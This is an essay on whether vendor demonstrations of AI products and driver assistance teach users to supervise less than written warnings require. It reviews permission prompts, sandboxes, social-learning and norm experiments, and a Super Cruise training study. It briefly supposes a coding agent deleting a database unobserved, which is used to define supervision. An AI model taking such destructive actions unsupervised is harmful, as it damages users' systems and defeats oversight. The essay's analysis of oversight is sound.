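# How vendor demonstrations teach users how much to delegate to AI systems

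## What does a demonstration tell users that a warning does not?

Companies that sell AI systems tell customers in writing to supervise the systems, and they also show the systems at work. A written warning states a product's limits or the user's duty to supervise it, whether in a manual, on a screen, in fine print or in documentation. A vendor demonstration is any public showing of a product in use by its maker: a launch video, a live demo, an advertisement, a customer's clip that the company reposts, or an executive's account of using it. The two sometimes conflict. One Tesla advertisement features a 93-year-old using the company's self-driving software. Tesla's fine print still requires that person to watch the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*).

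Delegation means handing a task to a system and giving it some freedom to act before a person checks the result. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) regard that freedom as unavoidable, because a user who asks an agent to fix some code has not specified which files to change or which commands to run. The agent decides this, as well as how to report what it did. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition. Driver assistance involves no such transfer, since a driver who lets the car steer remains responsible for the driving.

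Supervision means watching, checking or approving what the system does in time to correct it, so a developer who learns from a log that an agent deleted a database last night has not supervised the deletion.

### How people supervise cars, coding agents and chatbots

Level 2 driver assistance, on the 0-to-5 scale published by the engineering society SAE, controls steering and speed together, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." The driver must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) repeats SAE's wording, under which a person is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the steering wheel. Some Level 2 systems permit hands-free driving,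 as the society's magazine, SAE Update (2022), noted, so the driver's eyes are a better sign of supervision than the hands. A Level 2 driver has to notice trouble whether or not the car gives any signal, while a Level 3 driver may wait for the car to request a handoff, the moment when the system returns control to the driver.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits code, runs commands and works through a software task over many steps. While it works, it may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. When it finishes, the developer can review the code by reading the changed lines, running tests and deciding whether to keep the result. *Agent approvals & security*, in OpenAI's documentation for its agent Codex, advises users to review the agent's suggestions as they would any other proposed change to a codebase. In its usual setting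 for a project under version control, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. In full-access mode, a coding agent acts on the user's computer without asking for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex this mode also removes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. OpenAI labels running without both approvals and a sandbox "not recommended". Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode, in which the user approves most actions, and an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

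Mittal and colleagues contrast agents with conversational models, which mostly supply information and recommendations and leave the work to the person. Chatbot users therefore supervise by checking the answer before they act on it, whether by opening a source, redoing a sum or asking someone who knows. An ordinary chat window lets them skip this check, and the errors are hard to see. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases. For legal work, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) recommends verification in proportion to the task and the tool, which requires the lawyer to know where the tool is weak.

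Users of any of these products can approve requests without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment, where the research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with automated review. The testers were also not working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might do better. Even so, the number of approvals is clearly a poor measure of attention.

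### Capability and conduct in the same video

Someone who watches a demonstration can learn what the system can do and how a competent person behaves while it runs, such as where a driver's hands and eyes are, whether a developer reads a prompt before approving it, or whether a chatbot user opens the source. Both become part of the viewer's mental model, which is their working beliefs about what the system can do, when it fails and what it needs from the user. A written warning mostly conveys an injunctive norm, a belief about what people are supposed to do, while footage of the maker's own staff at work can convey a descriptive norm, a belief about what people actually do.

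A demonstration can teach users how much to delegate even if the company doesn't intend it to. A video editor may cut approvals and proofreading because they are dull to watch, and viewers then cannot tell whether anyone checked the work.

Suppose a company sells an agent that pays a small firm's bills, and every customer sees an on-screen notice that the agent can make mistakes and that each payment should be checked before it leaves the account. In one launch video, a bookkeeper drops forty invoices into a folder, goes out for coffee and comes back to find them all paid. In another, the agent prepares the same forty correct payments, but she compares the amounts and account numbers with the invoices, finds nothing wrong and approves them. The agent performs equally well in both videos, which differ only in what the bookkeeper does.

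A customer who saw her leave for coffee may have read and believed the notice, but still taken it as something companies have to print. A customer who saw her go through the list knows what checking a payment looks like and roughly how long it takes. It matters that the agent makes no mistake in either version. If it had got an account number wrong and she had caught it, viewers would also have learned something about the agent's reliability, and nobody could tell whether the error or the checking had made them more careful.

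Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, offer a reason to expect that such differences could matter. In their model, users judge a system's trustworthiness from cues in its interface, documentation and output. People who lack the motivation or ability to study those cues closely tend to rely on mental shortcuts, such as treating other people's endorsement as evidence. The model concerns cues inside a product, so applying it to launch videos extends it. It makes an effect plausible, but experiments would be needed to show whether one exists.

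### The causal question and its rivals

To test what a demonstration adds to a warning, a researcher would have to give users the same warning, show them different demonstrations and compare how they supervise the system. That means recording behaviour, such as glances at the road, dangerous commands refused or sources opened. A randomised road experiment with driver assistance comes closest to this design. Ibrahim and colleagues also treat overreliance as behaviour rather than a feeling, and they note that trust does not translate neatly into reliance, because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. So a survey in which viewers of a polished video reported more trust would not show whether they supervised differently. To find out whether demonstrations matter *more* than warnings, a researcher would also have to show users the same demonstration with different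 warnings.

Outside an experiment, several other causes could produce the same behaviour as a persuasive video, including the product's name. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed its system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. In the United States it is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). If an American owner who has watched Tesla's videos stops watching the road, either the videos or the name could be the reason.

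Product design affects how much users delegate, even if they have never seen a launch video. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in auto mode. A developer who had been approving commands one by one and accepted the new default would have begun approving far fewer. Ibrahim and colleagues list added friction and indicators of uncertainty among the design features that change how much people rely on AI systems.

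Users also learn from their own experience how much to delegate. New users of Claude Code approve every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% as they gain experience, according to Anthropic findings reposted by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to be supervising differently rather than carelessly. A vendor's video might have encouraged the change, but months of mostly successful sessions would be enough to explain it.

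Enthusiasts may watch more demonstrations, buy earlier and delegate more, and they might have delegated just as much without the demonstrations. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes heavy users of a system that is still Level 2, but these owners are not a random sample of drivers. The evidence on how far temperament explains reliance is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a disposition to trust influences reliance, while *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites studies in which it did not predict reliance. Buyers also differ in other ways, such as technical skill or the length of their commute.

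Random assignment can address all of these rival explanations at once, provided that everyone in the experiment uses the same product under the same name. The groups then differ in experience and temperament only by chance. Usage data and court records lack this protection. For example, a rise in delegation after a launch video may also result from the better model released with it.

### When supervising less is reasonable

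Even if a demonstration leads people to supervise less, it is not necessarily harmful. Overreliance means relying on a system more than its reliability on the task justifies. Calibrated reliance means relying on it as much as its reliability and the consequences of failure justify. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, also identifies overreliance by badly adjusted trust, since the amount of use alone does not establish it.

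Agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for the software tasks that one leading model completes around half the time, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). A developer who used to approve every command and now approves few may simply be responding to these improvements.

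The improvement is uneven, however. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A video of an agent doing well on a task with an automatic test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on work that calls for judgment. Cotra's figure is also based on a 50% success rate, which leaves many failures for a reviewer to catch.

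Users can also rely on an AI system too little. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors accepted 26% of a simulated assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But when trust was low, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A demonstration that only frightened users could therefore lead them to reject correct output instead of accepting incorrect output. *From Process to Evidence* accounts for both errors by measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Overall accuracy can hide the difference, because a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually be right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts that as compliance because the person has not distinguished good advice from bad.

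How much users delegate should also depend on how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic argues that automated review is safer than the average user clicking through approval prompts, but it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using. Mittal and colleagues studied 73 experienced agent users, who rated more severe failures as harder to notice. A developer persuaded by a launch video to leave an agent unwatched risks a few minutes' work if the agent is rewriting a scratch file, but far more if it is working on a live payments database, where failures may also be harder to notice.

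## Why might people copy what they see and ignore what they read?

Some people ignore a warning because they never read it. Rice History Corner's *Friday Follies* (2020) reports an estimate by Laughery, a warnings researcher at Rice University, that only about 5% of car owners read the owner's manual. Most of the people his team surveyed used the manual as a reference book. The estimate is old and rough, and it cannot explain why people ignore a notice on the screen while they work.

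Another simple explanation is that advertising makes a product feel familiar, and people pay less attention to warnings on familiar products. Conzola tested this in a 2003 dissertation, *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*. He placed product advertisements in a magazine, varied how often readers saw them, and later tested what they remembered of the label warnings. In a further experiment, he varied the safety information in the advertisements. Readers felt they knew the advertised products better, but they did not rate them as significantly safer, and Conzola found no effect on their memory of the warnings. He did not test whether they obeyed the warnings. Still, if a vendor demonstration weakens a warning, mere exposure to the product is probably not the main reason, and the behavior of the people in the footage is a better candidate.

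### Learning by watching

Observational learning means picking up a behaviour by watching someone else do it. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied it in 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. They matched the children in threes by how aggressive they already were, then randomly assigned them to three groups of 24. One group watched an adult attack an inflated doll, another watched an adult quietly assemble a construction toy, and the third saw no adult model. The attacker did things that a child was unlikely to invent, such as sitting on the doll to punch its nose and hitting its head with a mallet.

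Ten minutes later the experimenter mildly frustrated each child by offering some attractive toys and then taking them away. The child then played for twenty minutes in another room with a smaller doll, a mallet and other toys, without the adult model present. All but two of the children who had watched the attack repeated some of its distinctive acts, while about 70% of the other children showed none. Ordinary punching of the doll, which children do without any example, did not differ reliably between the groups. The clearest effect was therefore on acts that the children were unlikely to produce on their own.

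Whether people copy a model also depends on what happens to the model. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes a 1965 experiment in which some children saw the model rewarded for the attack, some saw the model punished, and others saw no consequence. The children who saw the punishment copied the attack less than either of the other groups. When the experimenters then offered stickers and juice for every act the children could reproduce, all three groups did equally well. The children who saw the punishment had therefore learned the acts but held back from performing them.

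A launch video in which the presenter stops watching the system and nothing goes wrong resembles the condition without consequences. Watching on a screen rather than in person may not matter much. According to a reading on Bandura's work from the course provider Alison, a cartoon model taught somewhat less effectively than live or filmed models but removed children's restraint just as well. The distinction between teaching a behavior and removing restraint also applies to AI products. People already know how to approve a permission prompt without reading it, so a video could only make them more willing to do so. But a developer may not know that full-access mode exists, so a video could teach them about it. If observational learning is at work, developers who watch a presenter switch it on should later use that setting more than developers who only hear that many people let their agents run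 freely.

### What people do and what they approve of

What people do (the descriptive norm) usually matches what people approve of (the injunctive norm). In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) studied what happens when the two conflict. They proposed that a norm influences behaviour mainly when something draws a person's attention to it. They chose littering because most people disapprove of it, and the amount of litter on the ground shows whether people do it anyway.

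In the first experiment, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either covered the garage floor with litter or cleaned it. On the way to the car, some visitors passed a member of the research team who dropped a handbill, which drew their eyes to the floor, and others passed someone who just walked by. In the littered garage, 32% of visitors dropped their own handbill after passing the walker and 54% after passing the litterer. In the clean garage, 14% did so after passing the walker and 6% after passing the litterer.

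The decrease in littering in the clean garage suggests that visitors did not simply copy the litterer. They seem to have noticed how clean the floor was and taken the litterer for an exception. Neither this decrease nor the increase in the other garage was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two patterns was. A larger experiment with 484 residents of a university dormitory gave firmer results. The residents found fliers in their mailboxes, and 10.7% dropped them when the floor was clean. The rate was 3.6% when the floor held a single, conspicuous piece of watermelon rind and 26.7% when the floor was covered in litter.

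Cialdini and colleagues then added a sign of disapproval by sweeping the garage litter into piles. When visitors saw someone drop a handbill, 45% of them littered if the old litter lay scattered, but only 18% did if it lay in piles. Without the litterer to draw attention to the floor, the figures were 33% and 29%. The researchers caution against concluding that descriptive norms are generally stronger than injunctive ones, because in their theory the outcome depends on what people are paying attention to. A customer who remembers a launch video may follow the presenter's example, but a well-timed notice could draw the customer's attention back to the rule.

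Norm theory also implies that if a company credibly reported that most of its engineers read every change an agent makes, customers would check more, even if they never saw an engineer do it. One careless presenter would also influence viewers less if they knew that the presenter's colleagues were careful.

That last prediction has become harder to defend. *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues. People again littered more in littered places, but even one piece of litter could lead them to break the rule. A single piece of litter, which had seemed to make people more careful, may therefore make them less careful, as ordinary imitation would suggest.

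Dear-Ferguson (2025), in the dissertation *Hiding in Plain Sites*, showed online participants videos of clean and littered places and asked what they would do there. In one of the three studies, adding an anti-littering sign to some of the videos did not change how common participants thought littering was or how strongly they thought others disapproved of it. In several settings, participants did not recognise that the litter had influenced their intentions. If the same happens with product videos, asking customers whether a video changed their habits will miss part of its effect. But Dear-Ferguson measured intentions, and people may not do what they say they intend to do.

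Research more broadly does not show that people are generally influenced more by what they see than by what they are told. Verdugo-Lauterio and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 572 articles on environmental behaviour, in which descriptive norms (what others do) and injunctive norms (what others approve of) had similar effects, and people's own internalised standards predicted behaviour better than either. They also describe research in which some people who used little household electricity began to use more after learning how they compared with others. Similarly, a developer who reads every change might start reading fewer after learning that the vendor's engineers don't read them all.

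### One other person next to the warning

Research on warnings comes closer to the situation of an AI user, because everyone in these experiments receives a written instruction while the example varies. McKenna (1988), in *Warning compliance*, a thesis that the psychologist Michael Wogalter supervised, had participants carry out a chemistry task during which they read a warning to wear a mask and gloves. McKenna varied how much effort compliance took and whether another person in the laboratory obeyed the warning. Fewer participants complied when it took more effort. One other person's example could raise or lower compliance whether the effort was large or small. Wogalter, Allison and McKenna published a paper on the same two factors in 1989.

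*Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) tested the idea again with a paint-spraying task. The first experiment measured how many participants used the protective equipment without any example to follow. The second added one person secretly working with the researchers, and participants used the equipment more often when this person did and less often when this person did not. In a third experiment with a larger group, the majority's behaviour had the same effect, even though some members behaved differently.

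One stranger is poor evidence of what most people do, so these results do not depend on a belief about the majority. The results suggest that an example has the most influence when and where a person decides whether to obey. A colleague at the next desk who approves an agent's commands without reading them might therefore influence a user more than a famous executive in a video from last spring.

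A more recent experiment had less clear-cut results. Trinity, Merrill and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Social Cues on Biosecurity Compliance in Livestock Facilities*, had 108 people play workers on a simulated pig farm for 18 rounds and paid them real money based on their earnings in the game. To leave the building for a well-paid task, a player could either take a shower, which protected the pigs but took time worth about $8.67 in the game's currency, or use the emergency exit, which cost nothing but risked an infection. An automated coworker took the shower, used the exit or stayed inside.

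The coworker's choice had no consistent effect on average compliance. Some players followed its example and others did the opposite, so individual behaviour varied more between rounds with an obedient coworker and rounds with a disobedient one. Trinity and colleagues conclude that social cues matter, which is fair as a claim about individuals, but a vendor could not infer that a careful presenter would make customers more careful on average. An on-screen coworker is also closer to a product video than a live one in a laboratory would be.

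### When the demonstrator has something to lose

Someone who recommends a wild mushroom and then eats it is more convincing than someone who only recommends it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls this a credibility-enhancing display: an action that people would have reason to avoid if they did not believe what they were saying. People who learn from others risk being misled by speakers who do not hold the beliefs they profess, so they benefit from giving more weight to beliefs that the speaker acts on. *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (Henrich, 2007; journal version 2009) derives the theory from the logic of natural selection and applies it to extreme cases such as martyrdom and animal sacrifice. The argument is theoretical and does not estimate how much a technology executive's habits would influence customers.

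An executive who lets an agent answer her email without reading the replies could lose a client over a bad one, so her habit is evidence that she trusts the agent. A presenter who runs the same agent on invented messages risks much less. Viewers should therefore find the executive more persuasive, even if both do the same thing on camera. Neither imitation nor norm theory explains that difference.

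The executive's example still has two weaknesses as evidence. If she only tells an interviewer that she never reads the replies, that is another statement, and it helps her sell the product. Even if she is sincere, she may have assistants who catch the worst mistakes and clients who forgive them. Her habit would then show only that the risk is acceptable for her, since a customer without assistants would lose more from the same error.

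Evidence from hospitals suggests that people pay attention to those in charge. *Factors affecting healthcare workers' compliance with social and behavioural infection control measures*, a review of research on disease outbreaks, includes reports that staff who saw colleagues or managers break the rules might break them too. In one study, more than half of participants thought that senior staff leading by example was the most important way to improve compliance. These are mostly workers' own accounts, and they cannot separate the effect of a manager's rank from the effect of what the manager stands to lose.

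### How little a filmed success reveals

A video may also change what viewers believe about the system's reliability. Suppose a company films five independent attempts at a task and publishes one that worked. If the system succeeds 60% of the time, the probability that all five attempts fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so the company has about a 99% chance of getting at least one good clip. A system that succeeds 99% of the time is almost certain to produce one too. The clip therefore barely helps a viewer tell the two systems apart.

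The table shows how much a viewer should learn if they start out thinking the 60% and 99% systems are equally likely. The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which compares how probable the footage would be with each system.

| What the company publishes | Probability with the 60% system | Probability with the 99% system | Viewer's belief in the 99% system afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success selected from five attempts | 99.0% | nearly 100% | 50.3% |
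| A single attempt, which succeeds | 60.0% | 99.0% | 62.3% |
| All five attempts, which all succeed | 7.8% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

A viewer who doesn't think about the discarded attempts will treat the selected clip as the company's only attempt and become too confident in the system. We can't tell from the arithmetic how many viewers make this mistake, but an experiment could measure it by showing everyone the same clip and telling only some of them that the company had made five attempts. If that information changes how much people rely on the system, beliefs about reliability are part of the explanation, because both groups saw the presenter do the same things.

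Rare failures are hard to see even if the company publishes everything it films. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of completing ten filmed tasks without an error (0.999^10 ≈ 0.99). To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, a company would need to show about 3,000 consecutive tasks without a failure, and few people would watch a video that long.

### When is a check worth its cost?

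Whether such rare failures matter depends on the damage they do. A user who wants to minimise expected cost should check when the probability of failure multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of the check:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the task fails, *L* is the loss if nobody catches the failure, and *c* is the cost of one check. If a payment error would cost $5,000 and a check takes $2 worth of time, a user should check when they believe the system fails more than once in 2,500 tasks. A user who believes it fails once in 1,000 tasks expects to lose $5 on each unchecked task and should check, while one who believes it fails once in 10,000 expects to lose only $0.50 and should not.

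A video of ten tasks completed without a failure cannot settle which failure rate is right, because the chance of such a run is 99.0% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one. A viewer who stops checking because of the video has therefore changed an important decision on almost no evidence about the failures that matter.

The formula assumes that a check always catches the failure. If the first user notices only three failures in ten, a check saves $1.50 on average, which is less than the $2 it costs. People who approve permission prompts out of habit may be in this position, and a more effective check would help them more than additional prompts. The formula also treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar saved. A small firm that could not survive a $5,000 loss has reason to check even when the expected loss is below $2.

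Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) describes people as making a rough version of this calculation when they see a warning, subtracting the drawbacks of heeding it from the benefits. The players on the simulated pig farm partly behaved this way. On average, 34% took the shower when the risk of infection was 1%, 60% when it was 5% and 89% when it was 15%.

Players were nevertheless more cautious than the formula recommends. An infection cost a player $50 plus that round's earnings, or about $115 at most under the game's rules. At a 5% risk, the expected loss was below $6, yet most players took the shower, which cost $8.67. When a gauge displayed the risk, 73% complied, compared with 49% when they saw a number, although the gauge also showed that the estimate was uncertain. People do respond to risk, but a warning's format can shift their behaviour about as much as a real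 change in the danger.

An experimenter could also use the formula to separate beliefs about reliability from imitation, by raising the possible loss after the video and seeing who goes back to checking. Someone who stopped checking because the video lowered their estimate of the failure rate to one in 10,000 should start again if the possible loss rises to $50,000, since the expected loss is then $5, while someone copying the presenter has no particular reason to change.

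### From car parks to AI systems

None of these experiments involved an AI product, and some differences between their settings and AI use probably weaken the effects. Other people can see whether someone wears a mask, but they can seldom see whether a chatbot user opens a source. *Follow or not?*, a study of compliance with public-health measures, compared descriptive norms in favour of compliance with norms against it. Compliance differed between the two by 0.97 points on the study's scale for highly visible behaviour and by 0.55 points for less visible behaviour. So norms might still influence someone who works alone with an AI system, though less than in public.

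A more serious difficulty is that people watch a launch video in one place and may use the product weeks later in another. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (1993), Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren studied littering again to see whether a norm's influence carries over from one setting to another. When they drew people's attention to the injunctive norm, littering fell even when the chance to litter came in a different setting. Drawing attention to the descriptive norm had a much less general effect. On this evidence, a warning that people have taken in could outlast the impression left by a video.

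Laboratory results may also exaggerate how readily people follow a bad example. Green argues in *Caution* that most warnings research cannot be taken at face value and often reveals little about how people behave outside the study. A participant in a chemistry experiment can reasonably assume that the researchers will not let anyone get hurt, so copying someone who leaves their mask off may seem almost risk-free. Drivers on the road cannot assume this, so the road experiment with driver assistance is a harder test of whether demonstrations change behaviour.

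## What happens when the warnings stay the same and the demonstration changes?

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports a study in which, between August and October 2019, 90 people in the Washington, DC, area learned to use a driver-assistance system and then drove with it on a public highway. Half learned from material that stressed what the system could do, and half from material that stressed its limitations. Both groups received the same basic safety information. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded by American motoring clubs, paid for the work. The study is the closest test so far of whether a demonstration adds anything to a warning, although the two groups' warnings differed more than the shared safety information suggests.

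### One car under two names

Everyone drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise. This Level 2 system works on mapped highways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. A camera tracks whether the driver is facing the road, and the system gives a series of alerts if the driver looks away for several seconds. Singer and Jenness covered the logos and invented two names for the system. Half of the drivers knew it as DriveAssist and learned mainly about its limits and their own responsibility. The others knew it as AutonoDrive and learned mainly about its capabilities and how much work it would save them. Within each half, a third of the drivers read a booklet, a third watched a video of about seven minutes, and a third went out on the road with a demonstrator. Singer and Jenness randomly assigned the drivers to these six groups of 15, and none of the drivers had driven a car with a Level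 2 system before.

The same researcher gave every in-person demonstration, driving three miles up a nearby highway and back. When he turned on DriveAssist, his manner was neutral, and he cautiously placed his hands on his lap, close to the wheel, and kept a foot near the pedals. When he turned on AutonoDrive, he moved his foot away, raised both hands dramatically and then rested his arms on the door and the centre armrest. He was also more exuberant, and he personally vouched for the system's usefulness and reliability. In both versions, he went through the limitations from a script once he was back in the car park.

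The videos made a similar contrast. The DriveAssist driver kept her hands on her lap near the wheel and reached over to adjust the climate control. In the AutonoDrive video, she put her hands behind her head and smiled, and at another point used both hands to open a bottle of water. The narrator of that video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. The booklets also contained a photograph of a driver in one posture or the other, so no group learned about the system from text alone.

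After the training, participants drove about 31 miles with a second researcher in the passenger seat, and filled in a questionnaire before and after the drive. Cameras filmed the drive, and Singer and Jenness analysed the position of each driver's hands and feet in four two-minute stretches. Near the far end of the route, the car reached the edge of the area where Super Cruise works. The system then returned control to the driver without advance notice, signalling the handover with a beep and a flashing red light on the steering wheel.

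### Nearly everyone knew the rule

Before the drive, participants chose among four descriptions of their role. Of the 90 participants, 88 correctly chose the one that let them take their hands and feet off the controls but required them to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Any later difference in behavior between the two halves of the experiment was therefore not due to one half having missed this basic rule. The driver in the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, also knew the rule.

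They did have different ideas of what the car could do. The questionnaire described eight situations that could end in a collision and asked whether the system would act to avoid it without the driver's help. AutonoDrive drivers were significantly more confident that it would in all eight, although Singer and Jenness considered the system unlikely to do enough in most of them. The table shows the percentage of drivers who thought the system probably or definitely would avoid the collision, before and after driving the car.

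| Situation | DriveAssist, before | AutonoDrive, before | DriveAssist, after | AutonoDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alongside starts moving into your lane | 4% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Slower motorcycle ahead in your lane | 53% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| Slower vehicle cuts in, leaving a very small gap | 40% | 67% | 71% | 82% |
| Stopped traffic ahead | 67% | 91% | 76% | 98% |
| Car in front brakes hard | 64% | 84% | 80% | 96% |
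| Construction worker standing in your lane | 16% | 27% | 20% | 29% |
| Mattress lying in your lane | 14% | 22% | 23% | 36% |
| Deer walking towards your lane | 7% | 13% | 11% | 11% |

Before the drive, the two training groups differed most about a car moving in from the side. Both versions of the training explained that the system responds only to vehicles in front, but the DriveAssist version emphasized this more.

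AutonoDrive drivers were also more open to doing other things at the wheel. Before the drive, 65% said they would be more willing to eat while using the system than while driving without it, compared with 27% of DriveAssist drivers. The figures were 62% and 36% for a hands-free phone call, and 45% and 13% for a call on a handheld phone.

Singer and Jenness ran many comparisons, so chance alone would have produced some significant results. They corrected for this only when they compared several groups on the same question. For questions about confidence in the system, they also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and roughly halve the p value (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect). Even so, all eight collision results stay below the usual threshold of .05 when their p values are doubled,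 and four would also survive a strict correction for eight comparisons on top of the doubling. The results are weaker for 18 other questions about whether the car could hold its speed and lane in places such as a tunnel or a toll booth. Seven showed a significant difference, and five would still do so after doubling.

### Hands, feet and the handoff

On the road, AutonoDrive drivers had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. The gap was wider in the first stretch, which began within about a mile of drivers first turning the system on, at 81% compared with 61%. Over the whole drive, AutonoDrive drivers also kept their feet off the pedals longer, 70% of the time compared with 54%. The researcher had asked drivers to use the system as much as they were comfortable with, and all six groups had it on for 92% or 93% of the route.

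The format of the training affected where drivers kept their feet more than the presentation did. Drivers who saw an in-person demonstration kept their feet off the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the booklet and 49% for those who watched the video. Drivers who saw the demonstration also took their hands off the wheel more in the first stretch of the drive, but the difference between formats was not quite significant (p = .065), and it was weaker over the whole drive.

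The video therefore had no more effect on drivers than the booklet did, which casts some doubt on the idea that people copy whatever they see on a screen. It was a narrated training video, and a launch video with music and a famous presenter might have a larger effect. But on this evidence, a dealer's test drive deserves at least as much attention as an advertisement.

Comparing the two in-person groups is a better test of whether drivers copied a careless demonstrator than comparing formats, because half of the in-person drivers had watched the cautious version. The in-person drivers had also spent longer watching the car steer itself, which Singer and Jenness suggest as a reason for their confidence. In the first stretch, those who had watched the relaxed demonstrator kept their hands off the wheel significantly longer than those who had watched the cautious one. Over all four stretches,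 no two of the six groups differed significantly on this measure, but with only 15 people in each group, moderate differences would be easy to miss.

Drivers who saw an in-person demonstration were no more overconfident in their questionnaire answers than other drivers. Before the drive, their answers mostly resembled those of the other groups, and afterwards they were less likely than the video group to think that the car would avoid a vehicle moving in from the side. But they relaxed the most. They may have copied how the demonstrator sat in the car, which explains their behavior better than an inflated estimate of the car's reliability does. Familiarity could also explain it, since a passenger who has just watched six uneventful miles has less reason to be nervous. Only 70% of them knew that the system would steer only on a limited-access highway, compared with 97% of the others.

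None of these figures measures supervision directly. Even the relaxed demonstrator did nothing Super Cruise forbids, and a driver who leans back may still be watching the road. Singer and Jenness filmed the drivers' faces but did not include gaze among their main measures, and Super Cruise's alerts would have limited how long anyone could look away.

Response time at the handoff is a closer measure of supervision, because an attentive driver should notice the beep and the red light and take the wheel. The 76 drivers in this analysis took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, with times ranging from a quarter of a second to 12 seconds. Singer and Jenness treated 4 seconds as the limit for an appropriate response. Format had a significant effect on whether drivers met that limit (p = .043), and those who had seen an in-person demonstration were the least likely to meet it. The effect of presentation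 was not significant (p = .22), although 23% of AutonoDrive drivers took longer than 5 seconds, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary page for the study (2020) lists these very slow responses among the key findings without mentioning the non-significant test.

Both handoff results are shaky. Singer and Jenness count 58 drivers who took less than 4 seconds and 15 who took more, but they do not account for the other three of the 76 drivers. Three drivers could be enough to move a result with a p-value of .043 across the significance threshold. They also chose the 4-second limit partly based on the distribution of response times. The researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened their times, and some drivers may have waited because they expected the researcher to speak up if anything was wrong. Some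 drivers had already experienced an unplanned handoff earlier in the drive, and these handoffs became more common as the study went on, possibly because the lower autumn sun caused more glare.

Two features of the study could have hidden a real effect of presentation. First, Singer and Jenness left out drivers who already had a hand on the wheel when the alert began, since they had nothing to retake. These drivers were the best placed to respond, and the DriveAssist half probably had more of them, because drivers in that half kept their hands on the wheel more. Second, the sample was too small. An experiment needs roughly 65 drivers for each presentation to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 23%, and this one had an average of 38. The p value of .22 is therefore poor evidence that presentation makes no difference to how quickly drivers take over.

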